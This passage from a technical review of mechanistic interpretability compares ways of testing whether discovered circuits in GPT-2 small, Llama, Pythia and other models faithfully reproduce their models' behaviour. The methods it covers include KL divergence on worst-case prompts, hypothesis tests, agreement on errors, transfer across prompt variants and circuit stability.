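| Full model | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Circuit | 1 | 7 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The means are equal, so the circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1. The circuit and the model also have the same accuracy, since each picks the wrong name once. The circuit does so on prompt 4 and the model on prompt 6.

Miller and colleagues computed the share of the model's logit difference that the 26-head circuit for indirect object identification recovered on each prompt. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes an artefact of this ratio that probably explains the outliers but is unlikely to explain the whole spread in the middle half. Measuring how much the circuit and the model actually disagree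 requires a metric that doesn't divide by the model's score.

### The worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the published circuits for indirect object identification, greater-than and docstring completion each differed most from its model. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which compares the two output distributions over the whole vocabulary. When they ran a circuit, they set the edges outside it to their values on a corrupted prompt.

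They ran the test on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task, in two versions. In the matched version, the corrupted prompt differed from the clean one only in the usual way, for example in its names. In the mixed version, any clean prompt could go with any corrupted prompt for the same task, so the place and the object could change too. They consider the mixed version fair because Wang and colleagues don't mention places or objects in their explanation of the circuit.

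| KL divergence | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, mean | 0.59 | 0.08 | 1.38 |
| Matched, 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 | 4.57 |
| Matched, largest | 8.83 | 0.60 | 9.97 |
| Mixed, mean | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
| Mixed, largest | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |

If a model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of e^−0.59, or about 55%. At 8.83, the probability would be about 0.015%.

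The figures for mixed pairs need some caution. One of the ten worst mixed pairs for indirect object identification has a divergence of 13.35, although the paper lists "Erica" as the top answer of both the model and the circuit. The model is nearly certain of that name, so a divergence this large would require the circuit to give it a probability of around one in 600,000. But the top token in a vocabulary of 50,257 must have a probability of at least one in 50,257, so either the divergence or the listed answer must be wrong. The examples for matched pairs don't have this problem.

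On the ten worst matched prompts for indirect object identification, the model names the recipient and the circuit repeats the giver. For example, one prompt about Alicia and Steven ends in "Steven gave a kiss to". The model predicts "Alicia", but the circuit predicts "Steven" with high confidence. Seven of the ten prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only when the object is romantic. When they grouped the mixed pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace", but also on some other combinations of object and place. Several of the worst cases involve a basketball, so romantic objects can't explain all of the failures.

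The docstring circuit also failed. In seven of its ten worst mixed pairs, the replacement values came from the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicted "file", which doesn't appear in the clean prompt. With matched pairs, it mostly predicted a wrong parameter from the clean prompt.

The greater-than circuit did much better. The worst mixed pairs combine a late start year such as 1694, which has only five correct endings, with a corrupted year ending in 01, for which nearly all endings are correct. Some divergence is hard to avoid in these pairs, but the circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten cases.

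In one of the worst matched pairs, GPT-2 small's three most probable endings after 1520 are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. The circuit seems to favor round numbers less than the model does. All six endings are correct, so this need not affect the probability difference.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a formula for how many prompts such a test needs. With 1,049 independent samples, for example, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. They suggest counting their million mixed pairs as only 1,000 samples, because the pairs come from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and so are not independent. The formula gives no bound on how bad the remaining 1% can be.

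*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks a stronger guarantee by looking for circuits whose output provably stays within a fixed distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region around each tested one. But replacing "drink" with "kiss" is a jump to a different input, which could easily lie outside a small region of this kind.

### Six circuits against an ideal

KL divergence has no natural threshold below which a circuit counts as matching the model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to supply one in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They listed the properties of an ideal circuit and turned each into a statistical test.

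The equivalence test, which checks for preserved behaviour, counts how often the circuit scores higher on the task than the full model. If the two are interchangeable, this should happen on about half of the prompts, and the test allows 40% to 60%. The independence test, which checks localisation, removes the circuit and tests whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the full model's. If they do, some task-relevant information must lie outside the circuit.

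Minimality is harder to test, because removing even a useless edge changes the score a little. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much removing a presumably useless edge changes the score. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that.

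They tested six circuits. Two were in compiled Tracr models, and a third was an induction circuit in a two-layer model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, share of x | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
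| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuit for indirect object identification scored higher than GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the greater-than circuit on only 7%. Neither is minimal. About 20% of the edges could go from the first and about 50% from the second with little effect on faithfulness. (The docstring result is less clear than the table suggests, since an appendix to the paper says that fewer than half of that circuit's edges matter significantly.)

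A circuit can fail the equivalence test for a harmless reason. The test doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail even if it gave the same answer every time. This may partly explain why the greater-than circuit fails, since its top answers usually agree with the model's. The test can also be too lenient. The invented circuit at the start of this section would pass because it scores higher than the model on exactly three of six prompts, although it picks a different name on two of them.

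Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it misses a real one. The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, because they perform identically to the model.

Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test, which compares each circuit with random ones. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than were both significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Both circuits therefore clearly capture something real about the model, although they fall well short of the ideal.

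### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

None of these tests separates the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues separated them in 2026 and found that circuits behave very differently on the two groups.

They reduced each task to a choice from a fixed list of answers. For indirect object identification, the list contains only the two names, and the model's choice is whichever has the higher logit. The choice is an error if it is the giver. They then scored circuits against the model's choice instead of the correct answer:

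correct agreement = share of the prompts the model gets right on which the circuit makes the same choice

error agreement = share of the prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit makes the same wrong choice

In the invented example, the circuit agrees with the model on four of the five prompts the model gets right (80% correct agreement) and doesn't reproduce the model's one error (0% error agreement).

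The model rarely makes errors on this task, so Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 test prompts to find 884 that it got wrong. They scored each circuit on all 884 and on a sample of 10,000 prompts that the model got right. Besides the 26 heads, they tested circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning.

| Circuit | Size | Correct, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Correct, resampling | Errors, resampling |
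|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must give the right answer. Under mean ablation, the 26 heads therefore name the recipient on about 85% of the prompts where GPT-2 small names the giver. Their normalised faithfulness under this ablation is 0.956, so the failure to reproduce the model's errors can't be seen in the average.

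The three automated methods missed the model's errors even though Zhang and colleagues had set them to reproduce its full output distribution, whether or not its answer was correct. EAP-IG does best, but its circuit contains a fifth of the model's edges.

Under resampling, the reference circuit reproduces more errors but also loses many correct answers. A circuit that answered at random would score 50% on both measures, so part of the increase in reproduced errors may come from more random answers.

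On other tasks, circuits can reproduce the model's errors. The small model used for the docstring task chooses among 14 possible parameter names and gets 35% of prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit of eight heads matches 77.1% of the model's correct choices and 35.8% of its errors. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges matches 65.6% of the correct choices and 69.4% of the errors, even though matching an error requires picking the same one of 13 wrong names.

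### Near ties, extra weight and a shift towards the giver

The circuit may disagree with the model on errors simply because models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and any small disturbance could then flip the choice. If so, the circuit would also disagree with the model on correct answers that were nearly tied. Zhang and colleagues tested this by matching errors with prompts that the model answered correctly with nearly the same margin between the two names. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

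Close calls explain little of the gap between agreement on correct choices and on errors for the reference circuit under mean ablation. The circuit still matched the model on 94.9% of the paired correct choices but only 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the gap shrank from about 57 to 40 percentage points, and it stayed positive for every circuit and ablation tested on this task. Close calls matter much more on multiple-choice science questions. For one Llama-3.1 circuit with 2% of the edges, agreement on correct choices fell from 80.0% to 46.7% on the paired prompts, below its 54.9% agreement on errors.

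Another possibility is that discovery methods are given too few errors, since only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the circuits were errors. Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC again and gave the errors half of the total weight. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. Because correct answers are so much more common, on 100,000 prompts the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but lose about 7,600 correct answers. Rarity also can't fully explain the mismatch, because Gemma-2 gets 38% of the harder science questions wrong, and a circuit with 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

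They also tried replacement activations taken from prompts that the model gets wrong. This raised error agreement on indirect object identification, but so did simply adding a constant to the giver's logit on every prompt, which makes the circuit name the giver more often and so reproduce some errors by chance. For a similar loss of correct answers, the constant shift raised error agreement at least as much as the replacements did. On a task with two answers, a rise in error agreement is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless it exceeds the rise from a constant shift.

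### Restoring heads that the circuit leaves out

To find out what the 26 heads were missing, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each another head at a particular token position. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising additions and then tested these exactly, on prompts separate from the final test. The search rewarded error agreement, slightly penalised each addition, and heavily penalised any fall in correct agreement of more than half a percentage point. It added 63 heads at particular positions.

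The final test used 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| 26 heads and the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| 26 heads and similar random additions | 17.3% to 41.3% | Not reported |
| 26 heads with a constant shift towards the giver | 20.4% | 98.9% |

The larger circuit reproduces 137 more errors and loses 106 correct choices. The constant shift, set to lose the same number of correct choices, reproduces far fewer errors. This is good evidence that the added heads carry information about which prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong. The improvement also holds under resampling ablation, where agreement on errors rises from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct choices rises too.

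But the circuit is more than three times as large. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

Zhang and colleagues then traced how the additions let the circuit reproduce the 137 further errors. Much of the effect comes from some of the added heads reading the object word, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second mention of the giver. The name movers then attend more to the giver and copy the wrong name. Patching only the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit's name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

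To test the object's role, the researchers replaced the added heads' information about it with information from a prompt that had "snack" in place of the original word, such as "bone". The circuit then gave the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed during the swap, 68 of those 107 answers became wrong again, so the object acts largely through these heads. The researchers could not identify which property of a bone matters.

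The second route runs through the first-layer heads from the previous section, which alter how later heads find the recipient's name. In the circuit with the additions, the name movers retrieve this name less and the negative name movers retrieve it more. Both changes favour the giver. Patching in only the altered keys at the recipient's name reproduced 35 of the errors.

The finding about objects fits the earlier result with kisses and necklaces. Wang and colleagues' short algorithm does not use the object, and no head in the reference circuit reads it, but GPT-2 small evidently takes it into account. The two studies found opposite failures, since the circuit is wrong on the romantic prompts but right where the model errs. Missing information about the object could cause both, although nobody has traced the romantic cases.

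### Necessary but not sufficient

Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit that is supposed to explain a model's behaviour. Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. In one of their experiments on science questions, they added a fitted constant to the score of each answer letter in a Qwen-2.5 circuit's output. On 169 questions, this raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and also raised correct agreement. The circuit had not changed, so it explained the model's computation no better than before. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from interventions such as the "snack" experiment.

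Whether the test is necessary depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Zhang and colleagues argue that if an error vanishes in the circuit, the circuit can't explain why the model made it. This is clearly right if the goal is to diagnose failures. Someone who only wants to know how GPT-2 small picks the recipient could reply that a distracting object is not part of that ability, so a circuit for it should leave the object out. That position is reasonable, but anyone who takes it can no longer claim that the circuit explains what the model does on these prompts.

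### Tasks with almost no errors

Zhang and colleagues left out greater-than because GPT-2 small's top answer is always correct on Hanna and colleagues' data, which leaves no errors to reproduce. They also dropped two of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's tasks because the models made only seven errors on one and five on the other.

Researchers chose these tasks because small models do them well, but this makes it hard to distinguish an accurate description of the model from a correct solution to the task. A simple rule that always names the recipient, with no neural network, would match GPT-2 small's choice on 99.1% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts. The circuit of 26 heads matches the model's choice on about 98.8%. Overall agreement therefore can't show that the circuit describes GPT-2 small better than the rule does. Only the remaining 0.9% of prompts can show how the model departs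 from the rule.

Researchers make this worse when they drop the prompts on which a model does poorly, as Hanna and colleagues did for one of their six tasks, because those prompts would best separate the two.

*Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for a separate circuit for each prompt, found normalised faithfulness unreliable on a harder task, MMLU, which is a broad set of exam questions. The measure divides by a gap that can be close to zero on questions that are hard for the model. Agreement between choices avoids that division, so it suits such tasks better.

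Easy tasks can still test circuits more strictly than they usually do. Prompts for indirect object identification are easy to generate, so researchers can collect hundreds of errors even if the model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts. For greater-than, they could check whether the circuit picks the same ending as the model, not just a correct one. This would catch cases like 1520, where the model predicts 30 and the circuit predicts 21.

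Subject-verb agreement may be the most promising of the three tasks for comparing a circuit's errors with the model's, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it. Pythia-1B gets about 5% of Yao and colleagues' sentence pairs wrong, so researchers could check whether the attractors that cause the model's errors also cause errors in the circuit.

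## Whether one task has one circuit

The tests so far treat all the prompts for a task as if the model handled them with a single mechanism. Discovery methods do the same, because they score every edge on every prompt, average the scores and return one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that no step in this procedure checks whether the model handles all the prompts the same way. The procedure would return one circuit even if the model used two mechanisms.

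The opposite mistake is also possible. A discovery method can find different circuits for two sets of prompts that the model handles in the same way, because several subgraphs may be equally good. Researchers have looked for both mistakes by varying the prompts within one task.

### Repeating the recipient's name

Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small usually still names the recipient when both names occur twice, but they tested only the full model on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also tested the 26-head circuit. They added a second mention of the recipient by inserting "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to", and a third by also inserting "Mary sat on a bench". The table gives the logit differences, with each circuit's share of the model's score in brackets.

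| Mentions of the recipient | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

The original circuit does far better than the full model here, even though it is supposed to work by ruling out the repeated name and these prompts repeat both names. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how they tested the circuit. In the full model, the duplicate token heads respond at both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and both signals reach the S-inhibition heads. But the circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at S2, the second "John", because ordinary prompts repeat no other name. The test ablates them everywhere else, including at the second "Mary", so only the signal for "John" remains. The circuit therefore suppresses "John" and gives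 the right answer.

They call this "S2 hacking". It results from the ablation and does not occur in the full GPT-2 small. The attention patterns support this explanation. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to get the answer right.

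The researchers repeated the original path patching to find out how the model handles these prompts. They found the same 26 heads and no new ones. The duplicate token heads also act at the extra mentions of "Mary", where they push the answer towards "John". Each extra mention adds 10 edges to the circuit, which grows from 110 edges to 120 with one extra mention and 130 with two. The original circuit makes up 92% and 85% of the edges in these larger circuits.

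Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, since the researchers started from the original circuit and only added to it. The path patching is better evidence that GPT-2 small uses the same heads. The new circuits are incomplete and don't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The order of the names partly explains the choice. With two mentions of each name, the model's logit difference is 2.83 if the recipient comes first and 1.20 if the giver does. Previous token head 2.2 attends about twice as much to whichever name comes first.

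### Seven kinds of prompt

Rai and colleagues compared circuits across more varied prompts for indirect object identification. They used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each of seven variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

| Variant | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A mixture of the next two | |
| Recipient first (ABBA) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
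| Giver first (BABA) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Passive | When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by | Mary |
| Recipient repeated | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was on the phone. John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Three people | When Ann, Tom and Sam went to the store, Tom and Ann gave a drink to | Sam |
| Letters | When Person A and Person B went to the store, Person A gave a drink to Person | B |

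They then tested each circuit on another variant's prompts and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on those prompts. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if its faithfulness was lower by more than the random variation, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. They compared only variants that differ in one respect, which gives seven pairs per model.

| Model | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
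|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 4 |

The four pairs that fail both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them pair name prompts with letter prompts, a combination that fails in every model. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit has a faithfulness of 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit has a faithfulness of 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. But the prompts also differ in format, which may matter more than the change from names to letters. The letter prompts put "Person" before every letter and end in "Person" instead of "to", so a model could copy what followed an earlier "Person".

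The fourth pair, in Llama, is prompts with three people and prompts with a repeated recipient. One direction barely counts as a failure, because faithfulness is 0.91 against 0.98, and that gap of 0.07 is only slightly larger than the estimated random variation of about 0.05.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. One-way transfer can also happen because one of the circuits is poor. In GPT-2 small, the giver-first circuit has a faithfulness of 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, but the recipient-first circuit itself reaches only 0.59 on them.

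The researchers also repeated some of the GPT-2 comparisons with exact patching of each edge, which produced much better circuits. The table gives faithfulness on the second variant in each row.

| Circuit found on | Tested on | Transferred circuit | The test variant's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | Giver first | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Giver first | Recipient first | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary | Recipient repeated | 0.95 | 0.92 |
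| Recipient repeated | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary | Letters | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Letters | Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.94 |

With exact patching, transfer is still one-way for name order and still fails in both directions for letters. But the circuits for ordinary prompts and prompts with a repeated recipient transfer in both directions, whereas EAP-IG had found only one-way transfer. This agrees with Nainani and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small uses the same heads for both kinds of prompt. At least one of the 14 one-way results therefore seems to come from the discovery method.

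The transfer rule is also flawed because it counts only a shortfall as a failure, so a circuit that scores far above the model passes. The original circuit's score of 2.59 on prompts with three mentions of the recipient would count as a successful transfer, even though the circuit behaves nothing like the model there.

### Two tasks in one faithful circuit

Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from different tasks to see what happens when a dataset definitely contains two mechanisms. One mixture for GPT-2 small combined indirect object identification with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names.

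| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on indirect objects | Faithfulness on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequences only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task. The mixed circuit has the same number of edges as each of them and does as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 27% are in both single-task circuits, 39% are only in the indirect-object circuit, 32% are only in the sequence circuit, and 2% are in neither. The method has combined parts of two circuits, but someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its score could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

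This doesn't happen with every mixture. When the researchers used EAP on a mixture of addition and a task about which object is in which box, Llama's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on the box task. The proportions also matter, since indirect object prompts had to make up about 40% of the GPT-2 mixture before the mixed circuit did as well on them as a circuit found from those prompts alone. A mechanism that the model uses on only a few prompts could therefore be missing from the averaged circuit.

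As a remedy, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their version clusters prompts by which edges score highly on each one, and it works best where the differences are already large. It separated the mixed tasks without using task labels, as well as the pairs of variants that had failed to transfer both ways. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

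### A circuit for each prompt

One can avoid averaging altogether by tracing each prompt separately. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this with a method called ACC++, which needs a single run of the model and no corrupted prompt. It asks why a head attends from one position to another. If x is the vector at the position the head attends from and y the vector at the position it attends to, the head's attention score before normalisation is

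attention score = xᵀΩy = Σ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

Here Ω is a fixed matrix for each head. A standard decomposition splits it into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ. The head attends strongly when x contains uₖ and y contains the matching vₖ for a pair with a large σₖ. ACC++ computes each earlier component's contribution along each direction, then removes the most important contributions one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges of the circuit. ACC++ then repeats this for the heads they came from.

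An edge in such a circuit specifies what one component sends to another. Franco and colleagues call this content a signal. Two prompts can use the same heads and connections but different signals.

They traced prompts from 15 templates in both name orders, using only prompts the model got right, and clustered the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording of the template made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters, grouped by wording instead. So even for a single task, which prompt features affect the circuit depends on the model.

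In GPT-2 small, both clusters use name mover head 9.9, but very different signals direct its attention in each. One giver-first example is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". At "Kelly", four heads write a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". This can't work if the recipient comes first, because the second name is then the giver's. On those prompts, head 9.9 instead relies on signals with vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

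The split into clusters is better established than this explanation of it. A language model wrote and judged the signals' labels, and by the researchers' test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small have a meaningful label. The comparison also uses just one representative circuit per cluster. The researchers did not put the giver-first signal into a recipient-first prompt to see whether head 9.9 would then choose the second name, and ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to write a signal.

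Still, the other studies also found that name order matters in GPT-2 small. Circuits found on giver-first prompts transfer to recipient-first prompts, but not the reverse, and head 2.2 responds to which name comes first. The original 26-head circuit came from prompts in both orders, so it may combine two somewhat different ways of controlling the same name mover heads.

### Another sample of the same prompts

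To interpret a difference between circuits from two kinds of prompt, one needs to know how much circuits vary when the kind of prompt stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG on all three tasks. They drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from one set of prompts and found a circuit for each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

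| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object identification | Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object identification | Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
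| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuits more than generating new prompts does. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly stable while individual edges fluctuate. But on indirect object identification in Llama-3.2 1B, the circuits' predictions differ from the model's on 66% of prompts with resampling and on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a gap, so the experiments may also differ in other ways, such as the number of prompts.

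The low figures for Llama partly reflect very small circuits. In another experiment with the Instruct model, the circuits for indirect object identification had between 3 and 12 edges. If two circuits of seven edges share six, their overlap is only 6/8, or 0.75. The resampled circuits for this task also disagree with the Instruct model on 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about the model's mechanism. GPT-2 small gives a fairer test because its circuits disagree with the model on only 11% of prompts. Their overlap is 0.67. GPT-2 small's perfect overlap on subject-verb agreement looks suspicious. The reported KL divergence is exactly 0, which would mean that circuit and model have identical outputs, yet their predictions differ on 8% of prompts.

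Part of the instability comes from real variation between prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge on single prompts in GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge may matter more when the model is more confident, so a varying effect doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism differs between prompts. But edges close to the cut-off will still drop in and out of the circuit as the prompts change.

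The greater-than circuits for GPT-2 small show the same pattern. When the researchers varied the settings of the discovery method, they got 330 circuits, which together used 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The two most frequent edges, from MLP 9 to MLP 10 and from MLP 10 to the logits, appeared in about 90% of the circuits, and both belong to the reference circuit. Most of the other edges appeared far less often.

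Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. Below that threshold, it is sensible to be cautious about interpreting individual edges, but the two circuits being compared may or may not do the same thing.

### Common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task fixed and varies only how common the words are. In the main task, copying, the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that samples words by frequency. They then ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

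Circuits from different bands differed in structure only slightly more than circuits from repeated runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. The circuits also worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own. Pythia-1.4B's circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others.

Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one band. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions helped the other bands almost as much as their own. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band. The researchers call this "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but do the same job.

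In Pythia-1.4B, transfer was asymmetric, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 72% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words have more edges. A difference in size can also produce one-way transfer without two mechanisms, but it can't explain the one-way transfers Rai and colleagues found, because all their circuits had the same share of edges.

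A smaller replication used subject-verb agreement, with an attractor between subject and verb. Circuits for three frequency bands again transferred well, with an advantage of at most 1.9 percentage points on their own band. Edges found for only one band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as they helped that band. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

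To check that their method would have found a difference if one existed, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but two mechanisms in a pretrained model may overlap far more.

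Word frequency has some effect on the computation. Pythia's answer forms in later layers when the words are rare. Transfer tests can't detect this, because the same circuit can produce the same answer in earlier or later layers.

### Keeping edges or keeping components

The result also depends on what the test preserves. Suppose a circuit contains head A, head B and an edge from A to the logits, but no edge from A to B. Edge-level evaluation gives B the corrupted version of A's output, because the edge from A to B is outside the circuit. Source-level evaluation keeps all outgoing edges of any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, so B receives A's clean output.

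For a circuit defined by its edges, source-level evaluation therefore tests a larger circuit than the one the method returned. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the difference in the copying task, using only the core of edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this core had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points. Most of the performance depends on edges outside the core, although the source-level results alone would suggest that the core is nearly sufficient.

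These figures come from a deliberately incomplete circuit in one task, so they are not a general estimate of how much source-level evaluation inflates scores. Source-level evaluation can also lower scores. The 26-head circuit for indirect object identification scored higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads. In either case, comparing edges requires a test that preserves only those edges.

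### A different computation or a different subgraph

The evidence supports different conclusions for different changes to the prompts.

| Change | What it most likely alters | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of the same prompts | The subgraph returned | Good for copying, where circuits from repeated runs transfer almost perfectly |
| Rarer or commoner words | The subgraph, and how early the model settles on an answer | Good for copying in Pythia, more limited for agreement |
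| A second mention of the recipient | The signals reaching the same heads | Good for GPT-2 small, from path patching and exact edge patching |
| Name order | Some of the signals that steer the name movers | Moderate for GPT-2 small, where three methods agree that order matters |
| Names replaced by letters | The computation, at least in part | Fairly good, though the prompt format changes too |

Overlap between circuits doesn't distinguish these cases. Across all four of Rai and colleagues' tasks, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58. Low overlap may therefore arise mainly because the method had several edges of similar importance to choose from.

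Transfer in both directions is a better test if the circuits work well on their own data and the results are compared with repeated runs on the same prompts. Scores far above the model's should also count as failures, because otherwise S2 hacking will be mistaken for generalisation.

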